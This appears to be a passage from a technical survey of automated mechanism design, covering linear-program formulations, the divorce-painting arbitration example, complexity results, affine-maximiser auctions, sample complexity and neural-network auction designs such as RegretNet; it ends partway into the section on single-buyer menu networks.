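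Σₒ *q*(*o* | *t*, *r*) · *u*(*t*, *o*) − *p*(*t*, *r*) ≥ Σₒ *q*(*o* | *s*, *r*) · *u*(*t*, *o*) − *p*(*s*, *r*)

The left side is the participant's expected utility from reporting honestly, and the right side is the expected utility from lying. The values *u* are known numbers, so each side is a sum of unknowns multiplied by constants, which makes the condition linear. For Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility, the designer averages both sides over *r*, using the probabilities of the others' types. That leaves one inequality for each pair of *t* and *s*, whereas strategyproofness requires one for each combination of *t*, *s* and *r*.

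Individual rationality requires the left side to be at least zero, the value of staying away, either for every *r* or on average.

Finally, the program maximises

Σ Pr(*t*, *r*) · *q*(*o* | *t*, *r*) · *g*(*t*, *r*, *o*)

summed over all type profiles and outcomes. Here *g* is whatever the designer cares about. For total welfare it is the sum of the participants' utilities. A seller adds the expected payments, or maximises those alone.

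With *n* participants, at most *T* types each and |*O*| outcomes, the program has these dimensions:

| | Formula | 4 participants, 4 types, 4 outcomes | 8 participants, 4 types, 4 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome probabilities | *T*ⁿ · \|*O*\| | 1,024 | 262,144 |
| Payments | *n* · *T*ⁿ | 1,024 | 524,288 |
| Strategyproofness constraints | *n* · *T*ⁿ⁺¹ | 4,096 | 2,097,152 |
| Bayes-Nash constraints | *n* · *T*² | 64 | 128 |
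| Participation constraints, every case | *n* · *T*ⁿ | 1,024 | 524,288 |
| Participation constraints, on average | *n* · *T* | 16 | 32 |

The constraint counts are upper limits. A quarter of the 4,096 strategyproofness constraints compare a type with itself and hold automatically.

### Who gets the painting?

Conitzer and Sandholm's standard example is a divorcing couple who own a painting. An arbitrator can give it to the husband or the wife, keep it in joint ownership in a museum, or burn it. Each spouse is weakly attached to the painting with probability 0.8 and strongly attached with probability 0.2, independently of the other.

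| Outcome | Value to a weakly attached spouse | Value to a strongly attached spouse |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the painting | 2 | 100 |
| Joint ownership | 1 | 50 |
| The other spouse gets it | 0 | 0 |
| Burned | −10 | −10 |

The arbitrator wants to maximize expected total welfare and at first cannot use payments. The solver found a different rule for each version of the problem. The welfare figures in the last row follow from the stated values and probabilities.

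| Husband | Wife | Probability | Strategyproof, no lotteries | Bayes-Nash, no lotteries | Bayes-Nash, lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| weak | weak | 0.64 | husband | joint | husband 25/44, wife 19/44 |
| strong | weak | 0.16 | husband | husband | husband |
| weak | strong | 0.16 | husband | wife | wife |
| strong | strong | 0.04 | husband | burn | burn 5/11, husband 6/11 |
| Expected total welfare | | | 21.60 | 32.48 | 35.10 |

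An arbitrator who knew the spouses' true feelings would always give the painting to a strongly attached spouse if there was one, and would reach 37.28.

The strategyproof rule ignores both reports because both types rank the four outcomes in the same order. If the husband's report changed the outcome, both types of husband would prefer the same result, and one type would lie to get it. The same holds for the wife, so without lotteries only a constant rule is strategyproof. Always choosing the husband yields 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 100 = 21.6. Always choosing the wife or joint ownership yields the same amount.

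Under the weaker Bayes-Nash condition, the threat of burning the painting becomes useful. If a weakly attached husband and his wife both report honestly, he gets 1 from joint ownership when she is weakly attached and 0 when she is strongly attached, which averages 0.8. If he claims strong attachment instead, he gets the painting, worth 2 to him, with probability 0.8, and it burns with probability 0.2. That averages 1.6 − 2 = −0.4, so he tells the truth. A strongly attached husband expects 80 − 2 = 78 from honesty and only 40 from claiming weak attachment. The rule is not strategyproof, because a weakly attached husband who knew his wife was also weakly attached would claim strong attachment and get 2 instead of 1.

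With lotteries the arbitrator can burn the painting less often, and 5/11 is the smallest probability that keeps both spouses honest. This follows from adding the two spouses' expected payoffs, each calculated for a spouse who is weakly attached to the painting. The other spouse is also weakly attached with probability 0.8. In that case, if both are honest, the painting is worth 2 to whoever gets it, so honesty is worth 1.6 to the pair. A spouse who lies wins the painting with probability 0.8, so lying is worth 1.6 to each and 3.2 in total. The rule must cancel this gain of 1.6 when both spouses claim strong attachment. That happens with a probability of only 0.2, so their combined payoff in that case must be −8 or lower. If the arbitrator burns the painting with probability *b*, their combined payoff is 2(1 − *b*) − 20*b*, which equals −8 when *b* = 5/11.

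The probabilities 25/44 and 19/44 divide the gain from honesty so that neither spouse does better by lying. A weakly attached wife expects 0.8 × 2 × 19/44 ≈ 0.69 from telling the truth and 1.6 − 0.2 × 10 × 5/11 ≈ 0.69 from lying. Conitzer's dissertation rounds these probabilities to two decimals, which would make lying very slightly better for her.

Payments improve the result further. If the arbitrator can collect money and counts it as a loss to the couple, the solver returns a strategyproof rule without lotteries. The wife gets the painting whenever she claims strong attachment, and pays 2 for it; otherwise the husband gets it. A weakly attached wife gains nothing by claiming strong attachment, because she would pay 2 for a painting worth 2 to her. The painting always goes to the right person, and expected welfare is 36.88.

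A greedy arbitrator, who keeps the payments and must leave each spouse no worse off than without arbitration, again burns the painting, this time when both spouses claim weak attachment. He then has to pay each of them 10 in compensation. But a strongly attached spouse no longer has any reason to feign indifference, so the arbitrator can charge the full 100 whenever at least one spouse is strongly attached. He earns 23.2 on average, compared with 21.6 if he sold the painting cheaply to an indifferent couple.

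### Why lotteries make the search easier

To rule out lotteries, the designer forces every probability to be 0 or 1, which turns the linear program into a mixed integer program that is much harder to solve. Conitzer and Sandholm proved in 2002 that finding the best deterministic rule without payments is NP-complete, even for two participants and even if the objective is total welfare. Nobody knows a method that solves any NP-complete problem quickly on every input, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of them. If the designer can use payments and wants only to maximize total welfare, the VCG mechanism solves the problem immediately. If the designer wants to maximize revenue, *Automated Mechanism Design for a Self-Interested Designer* shows that the problem is NP-complete even with a single participant.

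The proof for revenue constructs a sale in which finding the best rule would also solve MINSAT, a problem known to be hard. The task in MINSAT is to set each variable in a list of clauses, such as "*x* or not-*y*", to true or false so that as few clauses as possible are satisfied. For example, if the clauses are "*x* or *y*", "not-*x* or *y*" and "*x* or not-*y*", the seller faces one buyer, who has five equally likely types, one for each variable and one for each clause. The seller's goods are *x*, not-*x*, *y*, not-*y* and one special good for each clause.

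- The buyer of type *x* would pay 5 for either good *x* or good not-*x*, and nothing for anything else. The buyer of type *y* is similar.
- A clause buyer would pay 6 for the special good of that clause or for any good the clause mentions.

The seller has to choose whether to sell good *x* or good not-*x* to type *x*, and likewise for *y*. These choices assign true or false to *x* and *y*. Suppose the seller picks *x* and not-*y*. The buyer of type "*x* or *y*" can pose as type *x* and get a good worth 6 for a price of 5, so the seller cannot charge that buyer more than 5. The same applies to "*x* or not-*y*". But the clause "not-*x* or *y*" contains neither of the chosen goods, so its buyer gains nothing by posing as another type and pays 6. Average revenue is (5 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 6) / 5 = 5.2. Each unsatisfied clause adds 1 to the total revenue across the five types, so a seller who could always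 find the best rule could also solve MINSAT.

The seller can avoid this puzzle by using lotteries. She offers type *x* a fifty-fifty chance of good *x* or good not-*x* for 5, which type *x* still values at 5. A clause buyer who poses as type *x* would pay 5 but get a good worth 6 only half the time. No buyer gains by lying, so every clause buyer pays 6 and revenue rises to 5.6, the most that any rule could collect.

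In general, for a fixed number of participants, the time needed to find the best rule with lotteries grows only polynomially with the number of types and outcomes. The number of participants must be fixed because each additional one multiplies the number of type profiles by *T*, and the finished table needs a row for every profile.

Allowing lotteries can never lower the best score, because a deterministic rule is a lottery rule whose probabilities are all 0 or 1. Conitzer and Sandholm noticed that lotteries must sometimes raise the best score unless P = NP. If the two kinds of rule always scored the same, the linear program would solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. They also gave a direct example of lotteries raising the score, with one participant who may be of either of two types and another whose preferences everybody knows.

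| Outcome | Participant 1, type A | Participant 1, type B | Participant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The rule should choose outcome 1 for type B. Ideally it would choose outcome 3 for type A, but type A would then pose as type B to get outcome 1. Without lotteries, the rule has to choose outcome 2 for type A, and average welfare is 5. With lotteries, it can toss a coin between outcomes 2 and 3 for type A. The coin toss is worth 1 to type A, the same as lying, so type A has no reason to lie, and average welfare rises to 5.5.

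### The first auctions

Conitzer and Sandholm reported their first experiments in *Applications of Automated Mechanism Design* (2003), using CPLEX, a commercial optimisation package. They began with a problem whose answer economists already knew. Two bidders compete for one item, and each values it at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 with equal probability. Under the solver's rule, the seller keeps the item if both bids are below 0.5 and otherwise sells it to the highest bidder. This is in effect Myerson's revenue-maximising auction of 1981, which includes a minimum price. The minimum price loses some sales but raises the price of others. With only one such bidder, a seller who asks 0.25 sells four times in five and earns 0.20 on average, while one who asks 0.5 sells three times in five and earns 0.30. The researchers posed the problem, and the solver found the auction for these five values only,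 not Myerson's general formula.

There was no general theoretical answer for two items. In the test case, each of two bidders values each item at either 1 or 2, all four combinations are equally likely, and a bidder who values both at 2 gets a bonus of 2 for owning the pair. The best Bayes-Nash rule earns 3.9375 on average. Conitzer's dissertation gives the VCG mechanism's revenue as 2.6875, although averaging over the sixteen equally likely pairs of types gives 2.625. By either figure, the designed auction earns about 50% more than VCG.

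The auction earns the extra money by sometimes withholding items, though it never sells one to the bidder who values it less. If both bidders report low values for both items, it sells neither. If one bidder reports low values for both items and the other reports a high value for only one, it sells that item and withholds the other.

A larger test had three bidders with eight types each, who could also regard the two items as complements or substitutes. This gives 512 type profiles and 16 ways to allocate the items. The solver took 5.90 seconds to find a rule with an expected revenue of 5.434. When one bidder values both items highly and each of the others values a different one highly, the rule sells both to the first bidder if that bidder reports them as complements, and splits them between the other two if that bidder reports them as substitutes. The rule uses lotteries, but the best rule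 without them has the same expected revenue.

That raised the question of whether a seller of several items ever needs lotteries, and the solver found a small example in which the seller does. There are two items, A and B, and one buyer. With probability 0.3 the buyer wants only A and would pay 1 for it, with probability 0.3 the buyer wants only B and would pay 1 for it, and with probability 0.4 the buyer would pay 0.75 for either.

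The best rule with lotteries sells A for 1, B for 1, and, for 0.75, a ticket that gives A with probability 0.75 and B with probability 0.25. The flexible buyer takes the ticket because either item will do. The ticket is worth exactly 0.75 to the buyer who wants only A, so that buyer gains nothing by choosing it over A. The seller therefore receives the most each buyer would pay, 0.9 on average. Without lotteries, the seller must offer the flexible buyer a definite item, such as A for 0.75. The buyer who wants only A will then also pay only 0.75, and revenue falls to 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.825.

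The solver also designed rules for sharing the cost of a bridge, some of which achieve things that an impossibility theorem excludes in general.

### What if the designer is wrong about the probabilities?

The linear program needs the probability of every type profile. According to the Wilson doctrine in economics, a good rule should not depend on such details, because designers often don't know them. Sandholm (2003), in *Automated Mechanism Design: A New Application Area for Search Algorithms?*, replied that designers often know a good deal. For example, a large company that buys from established suppliers has statistics on their costs and capacities, and "it would be silly to ignore" them. He added that a seller who wants the most revenue has to use the distribution, since Myerson's auction depends on it too.

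The reply is sound but incomplete. A wrong estimate only lowers the score of a strategyproof rule, but it can make lying advantageous under a Bayes-Nash rule, as in the first section's auction with two possible bids. In the painting example, a small error is enough. Under the lottery rule, a weakly attached spouse does equally well by lying or being honest, because the rule burns the painting no more often than it must. If the true probability of weak attachment is 0.85 instead of 0.8, two strong claims are less likely, and weakly attached spouses do better by exaggerating. The cruder rule, which always burns the painting when both claims are strong, leaves a margin and keeps them honest until that probability exceeds 10/11, or about 0.91. Optimisation tends to use up such margins, so a designer who doubts the estimates has reason to demand strategyproofness or build in some slack. Curry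 and colleagues describe another option, working from samples of past behaviour, since a designer is more likely to have records of bids than exact probabilities.

The program also takes a list of the participants' possible values as given. A rule that is strategyproof for the values on the list may not be strategyproof for someone whose values differ slightly from all of them.

### Fair or familiar, if the designer asks

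The rule that always awards the painting to the husband looks outrageously unfair. Joint ownership would have scored just as well, but the solver did not favor it because the objective did not include fairness.

Some unfairness can be removed without lowering the rule's score. When the participants are interchangeable, swapping their roles in the best rule gives another rule with the same score, and tossing a coin to decide which of the two to run still gives nobody a reason to lie. In the divorce example, the arbitrator then tosses a coin for the painting when neither spouse cares much about it. When both do, the arbitrator burns it with probability 5/11 and otherwise tosses a coin. Total welfare is still 35.10.

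In *Evaluation of Automatically Designed Mechanisms* (2003), Jameson, Hackl and Kleinbauer tested whether anyone would want to use such rules. They studied rules for combining ratings, such as those from conference reviewers. Suppose two reviewers give a paper 4 out of 5 and a third thinks it deserves 3. If she enters 3, the average rounds to 4. If she can see the other scores, she can enter 1 instead, which brings the average down to exactly 3.

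Jameson and colleagues generated a strategyproof rule for two reviewers, but when one reviewer gave the paper a 4 and the other a 5, it always chose the first reviewer's rating. Some cells of the table called for odd lotteries. The researchers doubted that a conference chair would adopt the rule. They also noted that if reviewers may still change their ratings after any lottery is drawn, a dissatisfied reviewer can make a tiny change to force another draw.

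They then compared generated rules with simple ones. The table below covers the case of two raters and seven grades, where a rater's dissatisfaction is proportional to the distance between the result and their own rating. Equity measures how evenly the two raters share the dissatisfaction. Both scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

| Rule | Total utility | Equity |
|---|---|---|
| Generated for utility | −0.82 | −1.49 |
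| Generated for utility and equity | −0.83 | −0.88 |
| Average, honest raters | −0.82 | −0.50 |
| Average, second rater manipulates | −0.82 | −0.99 |
| Coin toss between the two ratings | −0.82 | −1.63 |

Adding equity to the objective made the designed rule much more equitable with almost no loss of utility. But it was still only slightly more equitable than plain averaging with one manipulator. With three raters and five grades, averaging with one manipulator matched or slightly beat the rules generated for utility and equity, because a single manipulator has less influence in a larger group. These were mild tests, since only one rater ever manipulated, but they suggest that strategyproofness has little benefit in some everyday settings.

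In one version with three raters, the solver produced the median rule, which is familiar, needs no lotteries and, as in the library vote, is strategyproof whenever preferences are single-peaked. With two raters, the solver's rule used probabilities such as 0.9594 and 0.2202 but performed only as well as a coin toss, which needs only a probability of one half. Jameson and colleagues concluded that designers should compare generated rules with ordinary ones, and may sometimes prefer the ordinary one. The generated rule is still a useful benchmark because it shows the best that a strategyproof rule could achieve.

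Sandholm did not consider complexity or unfamiliarity a fundamental problem. He argued that participants don't need to understand the table as long as they know that they do best by taking part and telling the truth. That works only if they believe it. Anyone can check the argument for truthful bidding in a second-price auction in a minute, whereas a reviewer given a table of several hundred lotteries has to trust whoever ran the program.

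### Solving it anew each time

To see how long it would take to run a new search for every setting, Conitzer and Sandholm generated random problems with four outcomes and four types per participant. The objective was total welfare, and there were no payments. The solver's times are in seconds and date from 2003.

| Participants | Strategyproof, no lotteries | Strategyproof, lotteries | Bayes-Nash, no lotteries | Bayes-Nash, lotteries |
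|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 8.32 | 1.32 | 1.68 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 709.85 | 48.19 | 10.47 | 0.52 |

The pattern agrees with the theory. Lotteries make the problem easier, and so does the Bayes-Nash condition, which has fewer constraints. Adding outcomes hardly increases the running time, and the easiest version, Bayes-Nash with lotteries, took 1.56 seconds with 100 outcomes. Adding participants or types increases it a great deal. The same version took 33 seconds with seven participants, and with eight the program exceeded its 400-megabyte memory limit. Maximising revenue was harder than maximising welfare, and the strategyproof version without lotteries had not finished after six hours.

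Computers and solvers are now much faster, but the growth rate is the same. Conitzer's dissertation argued that small problems are worth solving because they can involve a lot of money. An auction of two Picassos, for example, might raise as much as the sale of a million plane tickets. Conitzer and Sandholm also hoped that people could infer general rules from the solutions to many small cases.

The number of types is the harder limit to overcome. Suppose two bidders compete for five items, each item has ten possible values, and each bidder's value for a bundle is the sum of the values of its items. Each bidder then has 100,000 possible types, and the table needs ten billion rows. If each bundle can instead have its own value, the number of types grows much faster. Ten items form 1,023 bundles, so even with only two possible values for each bundle, a bidder has 2 to the power of 1,023 possible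 types.

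## How can rules be designed when there are too many possible preferences to list?

The linear program needs a list of every participant's possible types. When a bidder can value an item at any amount of money, no such list exists, so the designer has to replace the continuous range with a grid of values. For example, two bidders might each value every item at any amount between 0 and 1, and value several items at the sum of their separate values.

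| Items | Grid step | Types per bidder | Type profiles | Strategyproofness constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 121 | 14,641 | 3.5 million |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1,331 | 1.8 million | 4.7 billion |
| 2 | 0.01 | 10,201 | 104 million | 2.1 trillion |

If each bundle can have its own value, the numbers grow faster still.

A grid also breaks truthfulness. Suppose the solver returns a second-price auction on a grid with steps of 0.1, bidder 2 wins ties, and software rounds every report down. Bidder 1 values the item at 0.59 and bidder 2 at 0.55. If both are honest, both reports become 0.5 and bidder 2 wins. If bidder 1 reports 0.6 instead, she wins, pays 0.5 and gains 0.09. A finer grid makes such gains smaller but the table larger.

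With a single buyer, presenting the table as a menu and letting the buyer choose makes a nearly truthful rule exactly truthful. With two bidders this can fail, because both may choose the same item. For the Bayesian case, Curry and colleagues list several procedures that make a nearly truthful rule exactly truthful while limiting the loss of revenue, but the result is only Bayes-Nash incentive compatible.

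### A family in which every rule is strategyproof

The designer can replace the table with a family of rules described by a modest set of numbers, where every choice of the numbers gives a strategyproof rule. The computer then only has to adjust the numbers, without checking incentive constraints or listing types.

The family that researchers use most is the affine maximisers. Each participant *i* has a positive weight *w*ᵢ, and each outcome *o* has a bonus *b*(*o*), which may be negative. The designer fixes all of these in advance. The rule selects the outcome *o*\* that maximises

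Σᵢ *w*ᵢ · *v*ᵢ(*o*) + *b*(*o*)

where *v*ᵢ(*o*) is the value that participant *i* reports for *o*. Participant *i* pays

(1/*w*ᵢ) · [ maxₒ ( Σⱼ≠ᵢ *w*ⱼ · *v*ⱼ(*o*) + *b*(*o*) ) − ( Σⱼ≠ᵢ *w*ⱼ · *v*ⱼ(*o*\*) + *b*(*o*\*) ) ]

When all weights equal 1 and all bonuses equal 0, this rule is the VCG mechanism. The proof that VCG is strategyproof carries over to the general rule, with total welfare replaced by the sum that the rule maximises. The weights have to be the same for every bundle. Likhodedov and Sandholm (2004) proved in *Methods for Boosting Revenue in Combinatorial Auctions* that a rule with a different weight for each bundle is not strategyproof in general.

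A seller can earn more by departing from VCG, as one of their examples shows. A strong bidder's value for an item is uniformly distributed between 2 and 3, and a weak bidder's between 0 and 1. Under VCG the strong bidder always wins and pays the weak bidder's bid, which averages 0.5. If the seller doubles the weight on the weak bidder's bid, the strong bidder still always wins but pays twice that bid, so average revenue rises to 1. Adding a bonus of 2 to the outcome where the seller keeps the item sets a minimum price of 2, which the strong bidder always pays. By Myerson's theory, no strategyproof rule can earn more on average.

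With several items, a bonus can also make the auction more likely to sell them together. In the next example, the seller subtracts 1/3 from every outcome that splits two items between two bidders.

| Bidder 1's values | Bidder 2's values | VCG | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.5 and 0.6 | splits the items, earns 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.80 | bidder 1 gets both, pays 1.10 |
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.8 | splits the items, earns 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.40 | splits the items, earns 0.53 + 0.53 = 1.07 |

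In the first row, the penalty cuts the total value of splitting the items from 1.5 to 1.17, so the rule gives both to bidder 1, who values them at 1.2. She then has to beat bidder 2's total of 1.1 instead of only his value for one item. In the second row, the bidders' tastes differ enough that the items are still split, and the penalty raises each price by 1/3. With two bidders, the penalised rule never earns less than VCG. If all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, it raises average revenue from 0.667 to 0.786.

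In November 2026, Okada and Mikami (2026) proved in *Revenue-optimal auctions for two additive bidders with two uniformly valued items* that this rule is optimal when values are spread uniformly between *c* and *c* + 1 and the seller must sell both items. Whatever *c* is, no strategyproof and individually rational rule earns more than the one with the 1/3 penalty, even if it uses lotteries or treats the bidders differently. If the seller may keep the items, the same penalty is still optimal when *c* is at least 91/15 (about 6.07), provided the seller also sets a minimum price for the pair. For values between 10 and 11, that minimum is about 20.05 and adds only about 0.00001 to the revenue. They verified the theorem in Lean, a program that checks proofs. It gives the first exact formula for an optimal auction with several bidders and several items whose values are independent, continuous and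 add up. Researchers have used values between 0 and 1 as a test case for two decades, and that case remains unsolved when the seller may keep the items.

### Searching over weights and bonuses

Likhodedov and Sandholm searched a slightly smaller family, in which each pair of a bidder and a bundle has its own bonus. With three bidders and ten items, this family needs 3,072 bonuses, while general affine maximisers need 59,049 even if the seller always sells everything. Both numbers grow exponentially with the number of items, but neither depends on how many values a bidder might have.

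Their program drew 100,000 sets of valuations from the assumed distribution, ran the auction on each, and averaged the revenue. It then changed the weights and bonuses a little, kept any change that raised the average, and repeated this from every point of a fine grid of starting values. This hill climbing is reasonable because average revenue changes continuously with the weights and bonuses, as they proved. The search may still stop at a local peak. They also proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always tell which of two values of a bonus earns more, even when all the bids are given. For larger auctions, they recommended starting from VCG, so that the search cannot end with less revenue than VCG earns.

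The gains were largest when the bidders differed. In one experiment, bidder 1 valued each of two items between 1 and 2, bidder 2 valued each between 1 and 5, and the pair was worth up to 1 more or less than the sum of the separate values. Average revenue was 2.85 under VCG and 4.20 under the rule that the search found, an increase of 47%. Searching all affine maximisers gave 4.21.

For the test case with two bidders, two items and values between 0 and 1, the 2004 search reported revenue of about 0.88, with a margin of error of 0.02, and a later search of the same kind gave 0.860. Tang and Sandholm (2012), in *Mixed-bundling auctions with reserve prices*, then allowed only three numbers to vary: a minimum price for each item and a bonus for selling both to one bidder. This let them write the revenue as a formula and maximise it exactly, which gave 0.871. The larger families contain all of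 these auctions, so the broader searches had missed better rules. The table combines Tang and Sandholm's figures with one for selling both items as a single lot and the two latest figures, from Okada and Mikami. The single-lot figure comes from *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (Curry, Sandholm and Dickerson, 2022), which trained affine maximisers with neural-network tools.

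| Rule | Average revenue |
|---|---|
| VCG | 0.667 |
| Penalty of 1/3 on splitting | 0.786 |
| Separate auctions, each with the best minimum price | 0.833 |
| One auction for the pair, with the best minimum price | 0.839 |
| Affine maximiser from a broad search | 0.860 |
| Bundling bonus and minimum prices | 0.871 |
| Best strategyproof rule from a neural network | 0.876 |
| Computed upper limit for any strategyproof rule | 0.892 |

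In *Automated Design of Revenue-Maximizing Combinatorial Auctions*, Sandholm and Likhodedov (2015) added search methods that use economic reasoning to skip unpromising parts of the search space. They reported far better scaling than earlier automated design, and the highest revenues then known for deterministic rules in the settings they tested.

### What does the restriction to affine maximisers cost?

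Roberts' theorem, which Kevin Roberts proved in 1979, seems to show that designers lose nothing by considering only affine maximisers. Under the theorem, every strategyproof rule is an affine maximiser if at least three outcomes are possible, money can change hands, and each participant may attach any value to any outcome. It is the counterpart, for settings with payments, of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, but it allows a whole family of rules rather than only dictatorships.

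Auctions don't meet the third condition. To meet it, a bidder would have to be able to attach any value, positive or negative, to the items other people receive, as Curry and colleagues point out in their survey. Auction models normally assume that a bidder cares only about her own items, values receiving nothing at zero, and never minds getting more. These assumptions mean a rule has fewer possible lies to guard against, so more rules are strategyproof.

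The following strategyproof rule is not an affine maximiser. One item is for sale, and two bidders have values *x* and *y* between 0 and 1. Bidder 1 can buy the item for the larger of *y*² and 0.25, and bidder 2 for the larger of √*x* and 0.5. At most one of them will want to buy, and if neither does, the seller keeps the item. Neither bidder's report affects the price that bidder faces, so the rule is strategyproof for the same reason as Vickrey's auction. The boundary between the cases where bidder 1 wins and those where bidder 2 wins is the curve *x* = *y*², whereas an affine maximiser's boundary is always straight because it compares two weighted values plus constants.

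The true optimum in an auction may therefore lie outside the family. The test case suggests that it does, since the best rule there earns 0.876 and comes from a search that was not limited to affine maximisers. The loss is small, though, because an affine maximiser that earns 0.871 collects more than 97% of the upper limit of 0.892. Ron Lavi, Ahuva Mu'alem and Noam Nisan proved in 2003 that, under some natural conditions, every strategyproof auction of bundles behaves like an affine maximiser once the bidders' values are high enough.

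### Learning from past bids

Likhodedov and Sandholm sampled from a distribution they had chosen. They also proved that no deterministic strategyproof rule that ignores the distribution can guarantee even a tiny fraction of the best possible revenue. With one buyer, such a rule is a fixed price, and the buyer's value might always be slightly below that price or always a million times above it. A seller who does not know the distribution can try to learn from records of past bids.

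The easy case is one item and one buyer, where the seller only has to choose a price. Suppose that five past buyers valued the item at 3, 4, 7, 8 and 10. A price of 7 would have sold to three of the five and earned 4.2 per buyer, more than any other price, so the seller posts 7. This method can go badly wrong if one of the past buyers was unusual. If the last buyer had valued the item at 100, the seller would post 100, which would have earned 20 per buyer, but would hardly sell anything again if few other buyers valued the item that highly.

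Peerapong Dhangwatnotai, Tim Roughgarden and Qiqi Yan proved that a seller who has only one past value and posts it as the price earns at least half the optimal revenue on average. The result assumes a regular distribution, which means that a plot of revenue against the probability of a sale never curves upwards. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the seller earns 1/6 on average, compared with 1/4 at the best price.

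How quickly additional records improve revenue depends on the market. Earlier theory considered the worst possible distribution of buyers' values for each number of records. *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (Hanneke, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps one distribution fixed as records accumulate. If some finite price is optimal, the gap between the seller's revenue and the optimum shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* with *n* records, so halving it takes about four times as many records. If values also come in discrete steps, such as whole cents, the gap can shrink almost exponentially. With no assumptions, a seller who ignores every price above log *n* still approaches the optimum, but with no guarantee of how quickly.

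All this assumes that the records are honest. Each auction in a series may be strategyproof by itself, but a regular buyer who knows that today's bid will set next month's minimum price has a reason to bid low. Advertising platforms that use past bids to adjust minimum prices face this problem.

When several items are sold, the risk of fitting flukes in the records grows with the number of adjustable weights and bonuses. *Sample Complexity of Automated Mechanism Design* (Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik, 2016) therefore studies the sample complexity of each family of rules, meaning the number of past auctions that is enough to ensure, with high probability, that every rule in the family has an average revenue on the records within ε of its expected revenue. The rule that earns the most on the records then has an expected revenue within 2ε of the best in the family.

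Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2017), in *A General Theory of Sample Complexity for Multi-Item Profit Maximization*, improved the bounds by observing that, for any fixed set of bids, revenue is piecewise linear in the numbers that define the rule. If a single buyer values an item at 7, for example, revenue equals the price up to 7 and is zero above that. The more pieces a family of rules can produce, the more easily it can fit chance patterns in the data. The table shows how many past auctions their bounds require, as multiples of (*U*/ε)², where *U* is the most a single auction could earn. It omits constant factors, so its entries are useful only for comparing rows.

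| Family | Multiple for *n* bidders and *m* items | 3 bidders, 10 items |
|---|---|---|
| Separate second-price auctions, same minimum prices for all bidders | 1 | 1 |
| Bundling bonus and minimum prices | *m* · (log *n* + *m*) | 111 |
| Weights, and a bonus for each bidder and bundle | *n*² · *m* · 2^*m* · log *n* | 101,000 |
| All affine maximisers | *n*^(*m*+1) · *m* · log *n* | 1.9 million |

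The first row assumes that bidders' values add up and are independent across items. To get within 1% of *U*, the multiples must be multiplied by 10,000, which makes about 19 billion past auctions for the full family. These numbers are sufficient for any distribution, and a typical one may need far fewer. But Balcan and colleagues showed in their 2016 paper that the growth is not just an artefact of the proof. Even with equal weights, a free choice of bonuses requires a number of samples that grows at least in proportion to *n*^*m*, which is 59,049 here. With a few thousand records, a seller may well earn more from the best rule in a small family than from a rule in a large family that only looks best on those records.

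Finding the best of all possible rules, rather than the best within a chosen family, can also require many samples of buyers' values. Shaddin Dughmi and colleagues proved that when a single buyer wants only one of *m* items and the values are correlated, the number of samples a seller needs to secure even a fixed fraction of the optimal revenue grows as fast as 2^*m*.

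## What have neural networks and language models added to auction design?

Nobody knows which strategyproof auction earns the most in the test case from the last section, where two bidders' values for two items are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the seller may keep the items. The best auction is probably not an affine maximiser.

Since 2017, researchers have widened the search with neural networks, which are functions that have thousands of adjustable numbers and can approximate almost any rule. As in the search over weights and bonuses, a computer adjusts these numbers step by step to improve a score, such as average revenue, on simulated bids. Raising revenue this way is easy, and the designs below differ mainly in how they keep bidders honest.

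### RegretNet: penalising the gain from lying

*Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2017) introduced RegretNet, which uses two neural networks that each take all the bids as input. For each item, the allocation network outputs the probability that each bidder wins it and the probability that the seller keeps it, which together sum to one. The payment network outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder, who pays that fraction of the reported value of what she gets, so an honest bidder never loses by taking part. For example, if she reports 0.8 for an item she wins half the time and 0.3 for an item she always wins, her expected value is 0.7, and with a fraction of 0.6 she pays 0.42.

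Nothing in this design stops bidders from lying. Training discourages it by penalising regret, the most a bidder could gain from a false report. In the notation of the first section, a bidder of type *t* facing reports *r* has regret

maxₛ [ *u*(*t*, *f*(*s*, *r*)) − *p*(*s*, *r*) ] − [ *u*(*t*, *f*(*t*, *r*)) − *p*(*t*, *r*) ]

A first-price auction of one item shows why the penalty matters. If two bidders with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 bid honestly, the seller collects the higher value, which averages 2/3. But the winner could have bid just above her rival and kept the difference. This difference is her regret, and it averages 1/3. A second-price auction earns only 1/3 and has no regret. If the score is revenue minus total regret, the two formats tie. With a smaller weight on regret, the first-price auction scores higher, although its revenue depends on bidders not lowering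 their bids when they could clearly gain by doing so.

RegretNet's training alternates between two steps. First, for each simulated set of bids, the program starts from a false report for each bidder and repeatedly adjusts it to raise that bidder's utility. The gain from the best false report it finds is an estimate of the regret. Second, the program adjusts the two networks to raise revenue and lower the estimated regret, and it increases the weight on regret as long as some remains. *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022) notes that the starting weights and rate of increase chosen by the designer control the trade-off between revenue and regret.

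Dütting and colleagues found that the trained networks closely matched essentially all the multi-item auctions that theorists had derived over the previous 30 to 40 years. Their approach also handled auctions too large for the linear program. With two bidders, three items and only five possible values per item, the linear program had about 100,000 variables and four million constraints and took 69 hours. RegretNet took just over nine hours and found an auction with lower regret, because the linear program has to round bids to its grid. They also trained auctions for five bidders and ten items.

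### RochetNet and MenuNet: one buyer and a menu

With a single buyer, a network can represent an exactly truthful auction. Dütting and colleagues developed RochetNet at about the same time as Weiran Shen, Pingzhong Tang and Song Zuo developed MenuNet. Both networks consist of a menu of bundles or lotteries with prices. The buyer gets whichever entry is best for her, and can always choose to buy nothing.

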